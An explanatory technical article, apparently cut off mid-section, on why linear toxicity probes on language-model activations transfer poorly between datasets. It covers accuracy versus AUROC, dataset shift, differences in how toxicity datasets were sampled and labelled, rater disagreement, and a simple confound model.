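# Why a toxicity probe trained on one dataset can fail on another

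## What a toxicity probe is and what its accuracy shows

A toxicity probe is a small classifier that estimates, from a language model's internal state, whether the text the model is processing is toxic. "Toxic" loosely means rude, obscene, threatening or hateful, but in practice it means whatever the raters of a particular dataset marked as toxic. To build a probe, researchers run many rated texts through a language model, record its internal state for each one, and train the classifier to predict the ratings from those states. This doesn't change the language model. People use probes to flag abusive text with little computation, to study how a model represents abuse, or to steer a model away from writing it.

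A probe that does well on held-out texts from its own dataset can do much worse on a second dataset also labeled for toxicity. It is hard to tell why from the original accuracy, because several quite different probes could have scored the same.

### From a text to one vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 24 layers, and each of its activations has 1,024 numbers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it, so the vector at the last layer includes contributions from every earlier layer. Researchers call this running total the "residual stream".

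A comment of fifty tokens therefore has fifty activations at each layer, and the probe needs one. Getting from many to one is pooling. A common way is to take the average over all T tokens:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Another is to keep only the last token's activation, since a GPT-style model lets each token draw on everything before it.

A linear probe's score on an averaged activation equals the average of its scores on the separate tokens. One toxic word in a fifty-token comment therefore adds a fiftieth of its own score to the comment's score, plus any effect it has through later tokens. In a five-token comment, the same word counts ten times as much. A probe trained on short outbursts could therefore under-score an insult in a long post because of the averaging alone.

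Researchers also choose which layer a probe reads. Waldis and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligned Probing* that language models strongly encode the toxicity of their input, particularly in the lower layers. But many probes, including the GPT-2 probe described below, use the last layer.

### Fitting the probe

A linear probe gives each text a score

s = w · h + b

The probe computes a score by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight, summing the results and adding a constant b. The vector of weights w is the probe's direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

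There are two usual ways of finding w. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and chooses the w and b that make the training labels most probable. The other method subtracts the average activation of the non-toxic texts from that of the toxic texts and uses the difference as w. It then sets b so that the point midway between the two averages scores zero. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (3, 1) for toxic texts and (1, 0) for non-toxic texts. Then w = (2, 1), the midpoint is (2, 0.5), and b = −4.5. A new text with activation (2.5, 1) scores 5 + 1 − 4.5 = 1.5, which is above zero, so the probe marks it as toxic.

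Both recipes take only activations and labels, with no definition of toxicity, so any property that correlates with the labels will help the probe fit them.

Researchers keep the probe simple, even though a larger classifier would usually score higher. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that the goal of probing, unlike that of ordinary classification, is to measure how easily a property can be decoded from the activations. A large probe may learn the task by itself, and its success is then weaker evidence about the language model. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey by Yonatan Belinkov, reports that people usually take good performance as a sign that the information is readable in the activations, and poor performance as a sign that it is absent. A newer review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), draws weaker conclusions from both results. High accuracy shows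 that the property is decodable, but this finding is correlational and leaves open whether the model uses the property. Low accuracy may only mean that the probe was not expressive enough.

### Accuracy and AUROC

The probe classifies a text as toxic if its score is above a threshold, which is zero by default. Accuracy is the share of texts it classifies correctly. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic text in which the toxic text has the higher score. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and chance level is 0.5.

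The two measures can disagree completely. Here are two invented probes scoring ten texts, of which two are toxic:

| | Scores of the toxic texts | Scores of the non-toxic texts | Accuracy at threshold 0 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | −0.4, −0.6 | −1.0, −1.2, −1.5, −1.7, −2.0, −2.2, −2.6, −3.0 | 80% | 1.0 |
| Probe B | 1.5, −2.8 | −0.3, −0.5, −0.9, −1.1, −1.4, −1.8, −2.1, −2.5 | 90% | 0.5 |

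Probe A flags nothing, so its 80% accuracy is the same as answering "non-toxic" every time. But it scores both toxic texts above all the others, and moving the threshold to −0.8 would make it classify every text correctly. Probe B flags one toxic text and scores the other below every harmless one. It scores the toxic text higher in 8 of the 16 toxic-harmless pairs, and no threshold raises its accuracy above 90%.

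This difference matters when someone moves a probe to a new dataset, because a handful of labelled examples is enough to reset a threshold, but fixing a bad ranking requires a new direction.

### The GPT-2 probe of Lee and colleagues

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a toxicity probe using a method that later work has copied. They were studying direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse continuations. To learn what DPO changes inside a model when it makes the output less toxic, they first had to find where GPT-2 medium represents toxicity.

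Researchers took 561,808 comments, each labeled toxic or non-toxic, from Jigsaw, a Google unit that publishes datasets of comments rated for toxicity. They ran the comments through GPT-2, averaged the last-layer activations over all tokens in each comment, and fitted a linear probe on 90% of the data. The probe was 94% accurate on the remaining 10%, about 56,000 comments.

How good 94% accuracy is depends on how rare toxic comments are. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018) reports that 89.83% of the 159,571 training comments in Jigsaw's public competition are benign, so a program that always answers "non-toxic" scores about 90% on them. Lee and colleagues do not give the toxic share of their 561,808 comments, and the size of their set matches neither of the two well-known Jigsaw releases. The competition has too few comments, since its test set is only about as large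 as its training set. The other release, Civil Comments, has 1,999,516 comments, 7.99% of them toxic, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). If Lee and colleagues' set has roughly the same share of toxic comments as either release, always answering "non-toxic" would score 90% to 92%. The probe would then remove between a quarter and two fifths of that program's errors, which is a real gain but a smaller one than "94%" suggests.

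The accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of mistakes the probe makes. If 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, an accuracy of 94% means 60 mistakes. If all 60 are missed toxic comments, the probe detects only 40 of the 100 toxic ones. If all 60 are false alarms, it detects every toxic comment but wrongly flags about 7% of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues don't report an AUROC, which would help distinguish these cases. One way around the problem is to test on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, as *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) does, which lowers the guessing baseline to 50%.

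Lee and colleagues describe their direction as an aggregate of all the signals in the model relevant for classifying an input as toxic. Strictly, the accuracy supports only a claim about signals relevant to this dataset's label. But the researchers did more with the direction than measure its accuracy.

Lee and colleagues next looked for weights inside GPT-2 that promote toxicity. The MLP block in each layer adds up 4,096 fixed vectors, each scaled by an amount that depends on the text. Each of these "value vectors" makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. The researchers picked out the 128 value vectors that pointed most nearly in the same direction as the probe. Many of these promote swear words, and some promote insults without swearing, such as "hypocritical", "coward" and "disgrace". When the researchers broke the 128 vectors down into their main shared axes, two of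 the top three promoted sexual vocabulary, one of them with a marked slant towards words for women. They attributed this slant to the dataset and the language model. The result hints that the probe's direction is close to directions that don't belong in a definition of toxicity.

To test whether these vectors affect the model's behaviour, the researchers subtracted them from the last-layer activations while the model was writing. They prompted the model with 1,199 sentence openings from the subset of RealToxicityPrompts that draws extremely toxic continuations, and scored the output with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text, and repeated the experiment on the larger Llama2-7b.

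| Change to the model | GPT-2 toxicity | GPT-2 perplexity | Llama2 toxicity | Llama2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.359 | 6.095 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.256 | 6.523 |
| Subtract one value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.171 | 6.518 |
| Subtract the main shared axis | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.246 | 6.504 |
| DPO fine-tuning | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.138 | 6.587 |

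Subtracting the probe's direction nearly halved GPT-2's toxicity score and slightly increased its perplexity. This shows that the direction affects what the model writes, which the probe's accuracy alone cannot show. It may not be the most effective direction to use, though, since a single value vector worked considerably better in Llama2.

The interventions also helped Lee and colleagues explain how DPO had reduced GPT-2's toxicity. Fine-tuning had left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged but made GPT-2 activate them less. The researchers reversed this effect by making seven of the vectors easier to activate, which raised the toxicity score from 0.208 back to 0.458.

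One of Lee and colleagues' toxic value vectors may represent swearing more than hostility. Given the prompt "Holy", the unmodified GPT-2 produces a swear word and then text about how glad the writer is to have got a book. After the researchers subtract the vector, it produces "Cow!" and something equally cheerful. The subtraction removed profanity from a sentence that insulted nobody. This is only one of the three example prompts in the paper, and it proves little. The researchers also used the probe to guide the writing of the toxic half of the 24,576 training pairs for their DPO experiment, so any tilt towards swearing in the probe would have carried over into those pairs.

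Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained probes the same way on four models and got similar accuracies: 95.6% for GPT-2 medium, 92.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1% for Gemma-2-2B and 91.0% for Mistral-7B. If about 90% of the comments are non-toxic, the Mistral probe is hardly more accurate than labelling every comment non-toxic. But accuracy was a poor guide here to whether the probe's direction had any effect, because subtracting it from Mistral's activations lowered the toxicity score of the output from 0.507 to 0.350. These scores come from a different automated scorer, so they aren't directly comparable with the ones above.

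Their results are also evidence against part of the earlier account. They took the 256 value vectors closest to the probe in each model and set each one's activation to its level after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity from DPO, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts spread over the whole network. A probe's direction can therefore summarize something that matters for the output without identifying the parts of the model responsible for it.

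### What can change between two datasets

Lee and colleagues measured their probe's accuracy on comments from the same collection as its training data. A second dataset can differ from the first in three ways, each of which has a name in machine learning. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the usual definitions, with x for the input and y for its label.

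In covariate shift, the distribution of texts, p(x), changes while the relation between text and label, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens, for example, when raters apply the same standards to tweets as they did to Wikipedia arguments. The shift would not hurt an ideal classifier, but it may hurt a linear probe, because the probe was fitted only on the kinds of text in the source dataset, and two properties that occurred together there can occur separately elsewhere.

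In prior probability shift, the share of toxic texts, p(y), changes, but the distribution of texts within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. This can lower accuracy sharply. Suppose a probe catches 60% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its accuracy is 95.1% when 10% of texts are toxic, but 79.5% when half are, even though its detection and false-positive rates haven't changed. Its AUROC would also stay the same, because AUROC compares pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

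This kind of shift also has an easy remedy. As *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected probabilities once one knows the new class shares. For a logistic probe with well-calibrated probabilities the correction is just a change to b:

b_new = b + log[π_new / (1 − π_new)] − log[π_old / (1 − π_old)]

where π is the share of toxic texts. Going from 10% to 50% adds log 9, or about 2.2. A text to which the probe gave a 20% chance of being toxic now gets 69%. The direction w stays the same.

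In concept shift, the labelling rule p(y|x) changes, so the same input gets a different label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example in which certain chest X-ray patterns once labelled bacterial pneumonia might be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020. With toxicity, one set of raters may mark any swearing as toxic while another marks only attacks on people. Moving the probe's threshold will not resolve this difference, because the two groups disagree about which texts should score highest.

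These categories overlap, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the same change can meet the definitions of both covariate and prior probability shift. If the text determines the label, adding toxic texts changes both p(y) and p(x) but not p(y|x). Real pairs of toxicity datasets tend to differ in all three respects, and "domain shift" is the general term for any of these differences.

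### Four explanations for a failed transfer

Suppose a probe has 94% accuracy on its source dataset and 70% on a target dataset. At least four things could have gone wrong.

The model may lack a shared toxicity feature. It might represent obscene abuse in one way and politely worded contempt in another, with nothing in common between them, and a probe trained on the obscene kind would then have no reason to respond to the polite kind. (A probe trained on both could still do well, simply by adding the two directions together, so its success would not prove that there is a common feature.)

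Alternatively, the model does have such a feature, but the probe learned something else. Perhaps swear words or a recurring topic were enough to predict the source labels, and the target dataset has toxic texts without them. The problem is then in the training data and the fit, and choosing better training texts might fix it.

The only problem may be a misplaced threshold. This happens when the share of toxic texts changes, or when all the target texts score higher or lower than the source texts for a reason unrelated to toxicity, such as length or format. The probe still ranks the texts correctly, like Probe A in the table above.

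Finally, the raters of the two datasets may have defined "toxic" differently. In that case, the probe might be reproducing the source raters' rule, and the 70% figure would reflect disagreement between the two groups of raters rather than a failure of the probe.

Two quick measurements help narrow down why a probe fails on a new dataset. The AUROC on the target dataset shows whether the probe still ranks toxic texts above non-toxic ones, and so whether the problem is the threshold. Training a new probe on the target's own labels shows how well a linear probe can predict them from the same activations. If the new probe also does badly, the information is probably not there in a linear form at that layer, or the labels are too noisy to learn. If it does well while the source probe ranks texts poorly, the activations contain information about the target labels that the source probe missed. The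 measurements don't show whether this is because the model lacks a shared feature, the source probe learned the wrong one, or the raters disagreed. Several explanations can also apply together. For example, a probe that mostly detects swearing would have the wrong feature, threshold and definition on a dataset where half the texts are toxic and politely worded stereotypes count as toxic.

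## How toxicity datasets differ in texts, labels and sampling

Researchers built the common toxicity datasets for different purposes. Some were studying quarrels between Wikipedia editors, while others wanted examples of prejudice that a swear-word filter would miss. Each group chose texts and wrote rating instructions to suit its purpose, so two "toxicity" probes may have been trained on quite different texts and labels.

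Eight datasets recur in work on toxicity probes and classifiers:

| Dataset | Texts | Size | Share toxic | What the label means | Who or what assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia personal attacks | Wikipedia discussion comments, 2004–2015 | 115,737 | 11.7% | Personal attack or harassment | Majority of at least ten crowd raters |
| Jigsaw toxicity | Wikipedia discussion comments | 223,549 | About 10% (training part) | Toxic, with five subtypes such as threat and insult | Majority of crowd raters |
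| Civil Comments | Comments on about 50 news sites, 2015–2017 | 1,804,875 | 8.0% | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave | Share of crowd raters, usually up to ten |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Half-sentences from web pages linked on Reddit | About 99,000 | 22% | As for Civil Comments | Perspective API score above 0.5 |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 statements about 13 minority groups | 274,186 | 50.1% | Demeaning to the group | The prompt given to GPT-3 |
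| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets from US extremist groups, 2015–2017 | 22,584 | 39.6% | Explicit or implicit hate | Human raters |
| SBIC (Social Bias Inference Corpus) | Posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites | 44,671 | 44.8% | Offensive, with the implied stereotype noted | Crowd raters |
| DynaHate | Sentences written to fool a classifier | 41,134 | 53.9% | Hate, with its type and target | Human annotators |

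The sizes and shares in the last four rows come from a comparison in *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset of the same name.

The first four datasets are more closely related than they look. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, two of whom worked at Jigsaw, built the personal attacks set and described it in *Ex Machina* (2016). TensorFlow's dataset catalogue cites the same paper for Jigsaw's toxicity set, although its raters judged toxicity instead of personal attacks. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) described Civil Comments, which Jigsaw's raters labelled using the published guidelines of Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity detector. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used Perspective API itself to label half-sentences. Perspective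 API had been trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. A probe that transfers from Civil Comments to RealToxicityPrompts has therefore been tested on new texts, but with much the same definition of toxicity. Transfer to the Implicit Hate Corpus would be a harder test.

### Finding enough toxic text

Toxic comments are rare, so raters who label a random sample spend most of their time on harmless comments. When Wulczyn and colleagues drew 37,611 Wikipedia comments at random, raters found attacks in 0.9% of them. The researchers then sampled users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking the five comments around each block. Of these 78,126 comments, 16.9% were attacks. By these figures, the blocked users' comments supply more than 97% of the attacks in the combined dataset. A comment from that sample is about 19 times as likely to be an attack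 as a random one, so anything typical of a heated dispute helps to predict the label, even if it is harmless.

Researchers have often built Twitter datasets by searching for keywords. Jaf and Barakat (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, give "Islam terror" as an example query and point out that such searches raise the share of hate speech but tie the dataset to particular topics and targets. A widely used example is Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset of tweets labelled as sexist, racist or neither. According to Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, many of the "sexist" tweets are about a single Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*.

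SBIC contains 1,816 posts from this Waseem dataset. Jin and colleagues removed these posts before comparing the two datasets. Anyone who trains a probe on one dataset and tests it on another needs to check for such overlap. Otherwise the test dataset may include texts the probe was trained on, and the transfer will look better than it is.

The Implicit Hate Corpus contains tweets selected by account. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) lists the groups behind the accounts, including white nationalists, neo-Nazis, Black separatists and anti-immigrant groups. These accounts posted both hateful and harmless tweets, so a probe can't tell the two apart just by recognizing how extremists write. It may still rely on the topics that angered those groups between 2015 and 2017.

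Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts by scoring sentences from the web with Perspective API and taking 25,000 from each quarter of the scale from 0 to 1, so about half of the 100,000 sentences score 0.5 or more. They then cut each sentence in two, kept the first half as a prompt for language models, and scored the halves separately. Just 22% of the prompts count as toxic. Usually only one half of a toxic sentence is toxic, and the scores of the two halves are slightly negatively correlated (r = −0.08). A probe trained on the full sentences therefore has more than twice as large a share of toxic texts in its training data as one trained on the prompts, even though both probes use the same dataset.

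Hartvigsen and colleagues generated their texts with GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. For each of 13 groups, they collected 20 to 50 benign example sentences and as many toxic ones, and prompted GPT-3 with samples of one kind at a time. GPT-3 tends to continue a list of sentences about Muslims, for example, with another of the same kind, whether neutral or demeaning. The researchers read the output, added the best sentences to the examples, and repeated the process, which gave them 260,012 statements.

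They generated another 14,174 with a method called ALICE, which sets GPT-3 against a toxicity classifier. ALICE scores each candidate for the next word by

½ log p_LM(word) + ½ log p_CLF(class)

where p_LM is the probability that GPT-3 gives the word, and p_CLF is the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen class for the sentence so far. If the prompt is toxic, the chosen class is "benign", so GPT-3 is pushed towards demeaning sentences that the classifier would pass. If the prompt is benign, the chosen class is "toxic", and the result is harmless sentences that set the classifier off. A probe that relies on the same cues as that classifier (a version of HateBERT, which specializes in abusive language) might do worse than guessing on these statements. But they make up only 5% of ToxiGen, and a score on the full dataset would hardly show it.

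DynaHate is entirely adversarial. According to Cheremetiev and colleagues, annotators wrote sentences to trick a classifier, the classifier was then trained on the sentences that succeeded, and the annotators tried again. One trick was to change a few words of a post so that its correct label flipped. The original and edited posts are useful for testing a probe because their labels differ but most of their wording is the same.

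These methods produce very different amounts of swearing. Hartvigsen and colleagues found no profanity, slurs or swear words in 98.2% of the texts in ToxiGen, 96.8% in the Implicit Hate Corpus, 83.3% in DynaHate and 71.5% in SBIC. The figures were only 30.2% and 26.1% for two large Twitter datasets from 2017 and 2018.

### The negative class

A linear probe's direction depends as much on the non-toxic texts as on the toxic ones, but most dataset descriptions include much less information about the non-toxic texts.

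The non-toxic comments in the Wikipedia datasets are mostly ordinary discussion between editors. Few of them are angry, so a probe can classify many comments correctly just by detecting anger. The same probe would have trouble with the Implicit Hate Corpus, where the harmless tweets also come from extremist accounts and may be just as angry as the hateful ones.

The negative class of Civil Comments consists of non-toxic comments on news sites. Borkan and colleagues report that 8.0% of all comments in the dataset are toxic, compared with 28.4% of those that mention homosexual people. Such mentions are therefore rarer among non-toxic comments than among toxic ones, which makes them a weak sign of toxicity.

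ToxiGen contains about as many machine-generated benign statements as toxic ones for every group, so that the mention of a group doesn't help a probe detect toxicity. But the two classes still differ in other ways. GPT-3 generated the benign statements by imitating examples from blogs and news articles, and the toxic ones by imitating examples from hate forums and Reddit, so some of the difference in style has probably carried over. The statements also differ in length. Toxic statements about women average 81 characters and benign ones 64, while benign statements about Black people are longer than toxic ones, at 112 characters against 103.

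ParaDetox, a dataset for training systems to rewrite rude text, pairs toxic sentences with polite versions written by people. Both versions have the same topic, so the classes differ mostly in rude wording. That makes ParaDetox a good control for topic but a poor source of implicit toxicity, since a contemptuous idea in polite words could end up in the non-toxic class. The classes in ToxicChat are much less closely matched in topic. It consists of messages that people typed to a chatbot, and its non-toxic class is everyday requests, which resemble neither news comments nor statements about minorities.

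### From ratings to labels

For Civil Comments, crowd raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and the dataset gives the fraction who considered each comment toxic. Researchers then choose a cut-off to turn that fraction into a toxic or non-toxic label. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), for example, counts a comment as toxic if a majority of raters did. Under that rule, a comment that four out of ten raters found toxic gets the same non-toxic label as one that no rater found toxic.

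When the share of raters who would call a comment toxic is near the cut-off, the label depends heavily on who happened to be on the panel, which no probe can predict from the text. If 40% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic and the cut-off is half, the comment should count as non-toxic. But a random panel of ten will include five or more people who call it toxic about 37% of the time.

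Other choices at this stage can change a dataset substantially. Hartvigsen and colleagues report that 44.8% of SBIC is toxic. Cheremetiev and colleagues count a post as hateful if its averaged offensiveness score is 0.5 or more, and they get 53.7% from almost the same number of posts. Following earlier work, they also drop the explicit hate from the Implicit Hate Corpus, leaving 18,666 tweets, of which 29.3% are hateful.

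ToxiGen varies the most between papers. Its full version labels each statement according to its prompt, assuming that GPT-3 followed the examples there. Human raters agreed with 94.5% of the toxic labels they checked. Cheremetiev and colleagues instead use the 9,900 human-rated statements and call a statement hateful when its two toxicity scores add up to more than 5.5, which makes 38% of them hateful. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023), a study of posts on the social network Parler, removed human-rated statements with low toxicity scores or disagreement between raters, which left 1,608. Two papers that report transfer to ToxiGen can therefore have used test sets with little in common.

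### Labels made by classifiers

Human rating is slow and expensive, so some researchers use a classifier to assign the labels. Gehman and colleagues used one because they needed to score at least 80 GB of text, which was too much for human raters.

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective API against human judgment. Three of them judged 100 documents from their web corpus and agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%, and the correlation between their judgments and the API's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. A probe that reproduced Perspective API perfectly would presumably have agreed with these three people no more often, and it would also have copied the classifier's systematic errors. Gehman and colleagues warn that such detectors overestimate toxicity in texts that mention minorities and in African American English, partly because they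 rely on individual words.

In the GPT-2 experiments of Lee and colleagues, the probe and Perspective API, which scored GPT-2's output, were trained on the same kind of comment under related definitions. If both put too much weight on swearing, subtracting the probe's direction would still lower the score. The measured drop is therefore weaker evidence about toxicity in a broader sense.

Probes trained on text from a named dataset can also have labels that come from a classifier. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used toxic comments from Civil Comments only as prompts for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. They averaged the model's activations over each response and labelled the response with a RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier, using a cut-off of 0.5. Their probes thus learned to predict the classifier's labels for Gemma's responses, which no human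 had rated. This is a reasonable shortcut for studying what happens to probes when a model trains against them. But if one of these probes failed on the original comments with their human labels, the cause could be the different texts, the different labels, or the switch from text the model writes to text it reads.

### One sentence, two labels

Under the definitions in the table, the same ordinary sentence can get different labels. One example is a statement that some ethnic group is naturally good at sport and not much else. Hartvigsen and colleagues use a sentence like this as an example of implicit toxicity, and it is clearly toxic under ToxiGen's rule. Raters looking for personal attacks could well decide it isn't one, because it insults no one in particular. Under the Civil Comments definition, the label depends on whether a rater finds the sentence "disrespectful" enough to leave the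 conversation over, and its tone is calm, even complimentary on the surface.

Suppose one commenter replies to another, "Congratulations on getting through the headline. The article is underneath." This would count as a personal attack in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), whose list of personal attacks includes sarcasm, condescension and accusations of ignorance. It would not count as hate speech in the Implicit Hate Corpus or DynaHate, because it doesn't target anyone's ethnicity, religion or other group identity. Yin and Zubiaga's review of the field, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), makes the same distinction between hate speech, which attacks people for their identity, and personal attacks, which target an individual and need not involve identity.

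Some labels are hard to explain under any general definition. One tweet in the Waseem dataset, labelled as sexist, tells Kat, a contestant on *My Kitchen Rules*, that everyone else has "fought hard too". Perhaps the tweet was part of a campaign against the women on the show, and the annotators knew this. The tweet alone would not give that information to a probe or to a rater for another dataset.

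Disagreements like these limit how well a probe can transfer, however it is trained. Suppose two groups of raters label the same 1,000 sentences and differ on 120 of them. The probe's answer on each of those 120 must be wrong by one group's labels, so its errors under the two sets of labels add up to at least 120. If the probe is 98% accurate under the first group's labels, it makes 20 errors there and at least 100 under the second group's. Its accuracy under the second group's labels therefore can't exceed 90%, even though the texts are identical.

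To find this limit for two real datasets, someone would have to re-annotate the texts of one under the rules of the other. This is slow, and Jin and colleagues could name only a couple of studies that had re-annotated a hate speech dataset at all.

### Disagreement between raters

Raters who follow the same instructions also disagree. To reduce disagreement, Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. They also removed raters who got fewer than 70% of a set of test questions right. Raters still did not agree unanimously on most comments. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, was 0.45, so raters disagreed a little more than half as often as they would have by chance. The researchers note that this is in line with other crowdsourced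 studies of abuse.

When most texts in a dataset are harmless, raw percentages can make agreement between annotators look much better than it is, because nearly all of the agreement is about harmless texts. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, two annotators agreed on 96 of 100 comments, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.69. These figures imply that both annotators flagged the same five comments as attacks, that they disagreed on four, and that neither flagged the other 91. They therefore agreed on only five of the nine comments that at least one of them flagged.

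Some of this disagreement comes from missing context. According to TensorFlow's entry for Civil Comments, raters who labeled a reply did not see the comment it was answering. Jigsaw later had raters judge 9,969 comments with the earlier comment visible. A probe trained on the main labels learns how raters judge comments in isolation, so it may disagree with raters who have read the thread.

Raters' disagreement also contains information that a majority vote discards. Wulczyn and colleagues trained each of their classifiers twice, once on the majority label and once on the fraction of raters who saw an attack. Training on the fraction gave better results every time, even at predicting the majority label. For their best model, AUROC rose from 0.959 to 0.966, and the rank correlation with the fraction rose from 0.59 to 0.68. These classifiers used short strings of letters instead of a language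 model's activations, but the method doesn't depend on the type of input, and a probe can fit fractions just as easily. Jigsaw has since published the individual ratings for Civil Comments, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports. It suggested that weighting raters by expertise or background might improve accuracy, but did not test this.

### Mapping labels onto a common scheme

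When datasets define their labels differently, researchers can map the labels to shared categories before comparing the datasets. Jaf and Barakat did this for ten hate speech datasets. They relabeled every kind of hate as "Hate" and labels such as "neutral" and "not abusive" as "Not-Hate". They discarded texts with labels such as "abusive", because those texts may or may not be hateful.

This made the labels uniform in name, but it also removed texts. One Twitter dataset, which distinguishes hate speech from merely offensive language, has about 24,800 tweets, of which roughly one in twenty is hateful. After the mapping, 2,860 remained, half of them hateful. Such a rule tends to remove borderline cases, on which a probe is most likely to fail. The resulting datasets still differed greatly. Hate made up 8.5% of one from the social network Gab and 73.4% of one from YouTube and Facebook, before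 Jaf and Barakat cut each dataset down to equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts. For the largest dataset, with 138,050 tweets, two of their tables contradict each other. One lists 112,787 hateful tweets and the other 25,263, so the two classes seem to have been swapped. A probe trained on the wrong version would rank non-hateful texts as more hateful than hateful ones.

Datasets can also use the same label for different things. Yin and Zubiaga describe a study by Fortuna and colleagues that compared classes from several datasets by their average word vectors. "Hate speech" in the Twitter dataset just mentioned was far from "hate speech" in the Waseem dataset, but fairly close to "identity hate", one of Jigsaw's subtypes. A test of whether a Jigsaw probe transfers to a hate speech dataset might therefore work better if the probe is trained on "identity hate" rather than on the general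 toxic label.

Jin and colleagues tried to measure how much of a failed transfer is due to definitions. Their task was to identify which group was targeted in posts already labelled as hateful, not to tell toxic text from harmless text. They matched SBIC's categories "women" and "LGBT" to Waseem's "sexist", and "Black", "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Asian" to "racist". With this mapping, a classifier based on the language model BERT and trained on SBIC was 93.6% accurate on the Waseem tweets, compared with 98.2% for one trained on Waseem itself. The mapping can't be reversed, because the label "racist" doesn't specify which of the four groups a tweet is about. Similarly, researchers can merge detailed toxicity labels into a single toxic class, but they need new ratings to split a single toxic label into insults, threats and stereotypes.

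For the opposite direction they used a method that needs no rated examples. It starts from the name of a category, adds words that BERT represents similarly, sorts unlabelled posts by how well they match the resulting list, and trains a classifier on the clearest cases. Jin and colleagues treat the word list as the definition of the category. This let them change the definition and the training texts one at a time, with SBIC posts as the test each time:

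| Training texts | Source of the word lists | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Waseem | 69.8% | 58.3 |
| Waseem | SBIC | 75.1% | 57.8 |
| SBIC | SBIC | 81.4% | 76.6 |

Measured by accuracy, the definitions account for 5.3 of the 11.6 points lost in transfer, and the texts for the other 6.3. The better definitions did not improve macro F1, which combines missed posts and false alarms into one score for each category and then averages the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Even with SBIC's word lists, the classifier never assigned a post to "Asian", because the Waseem tweets contain almost nothing on the subject.

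## How a linear probe comes to rely on a confound

In Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia data, signs of a heated dispute help to predict the toxic label, even though a dispute can be harmless. Such a property is a confound, meaning that it correlates with the toxic label in one dataset but isn't part of toxicity. A two-feature model is enough to calculate how much weight a probe gives to a confound and how badly the probe then performs on a dataset where the confound no longer correlates with the label.

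### Two features and one direction

Let y be +1 for a toxic text and −1 for a non-toxic one, with equal numbers of each. Let s be +1 for a text that has the confounding property, such as coming from a heated dispute, and −1 for a text that lacks it. The two agree with probability q. Each activation has just two numbers:

x₁ = a·y + noise

x₂ = b·s + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Toxicity affects only x₁, with strength a, and the confound affects only x₂, with strength b.

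Take a difference-in-means probe, whose direction is the toxic average minus the non-toxic one. The average of x₁ is a for toxic texts and −a for non-toxic ones. For x₂, a share q of the toxic texts have s = +1 and the rest have s = −1, so the toxic average is bq − b(1−q) = b(2q−1), and the non-toxic average is the negative of that. Subtracting, and then halving both numbers (which doesn't affect the ranking of texts), gives the direction

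w = (a, b(2q−1))

The confound gets zero weight only if q is exactly 0.5. Suppose that a = 1, b = 2 and q = 0.9 in the source dataset. Then w = (1, 1.6), and the probe gives more weight to the confound than to toxicity, even though the confound doesn't match the label in one text in ten.

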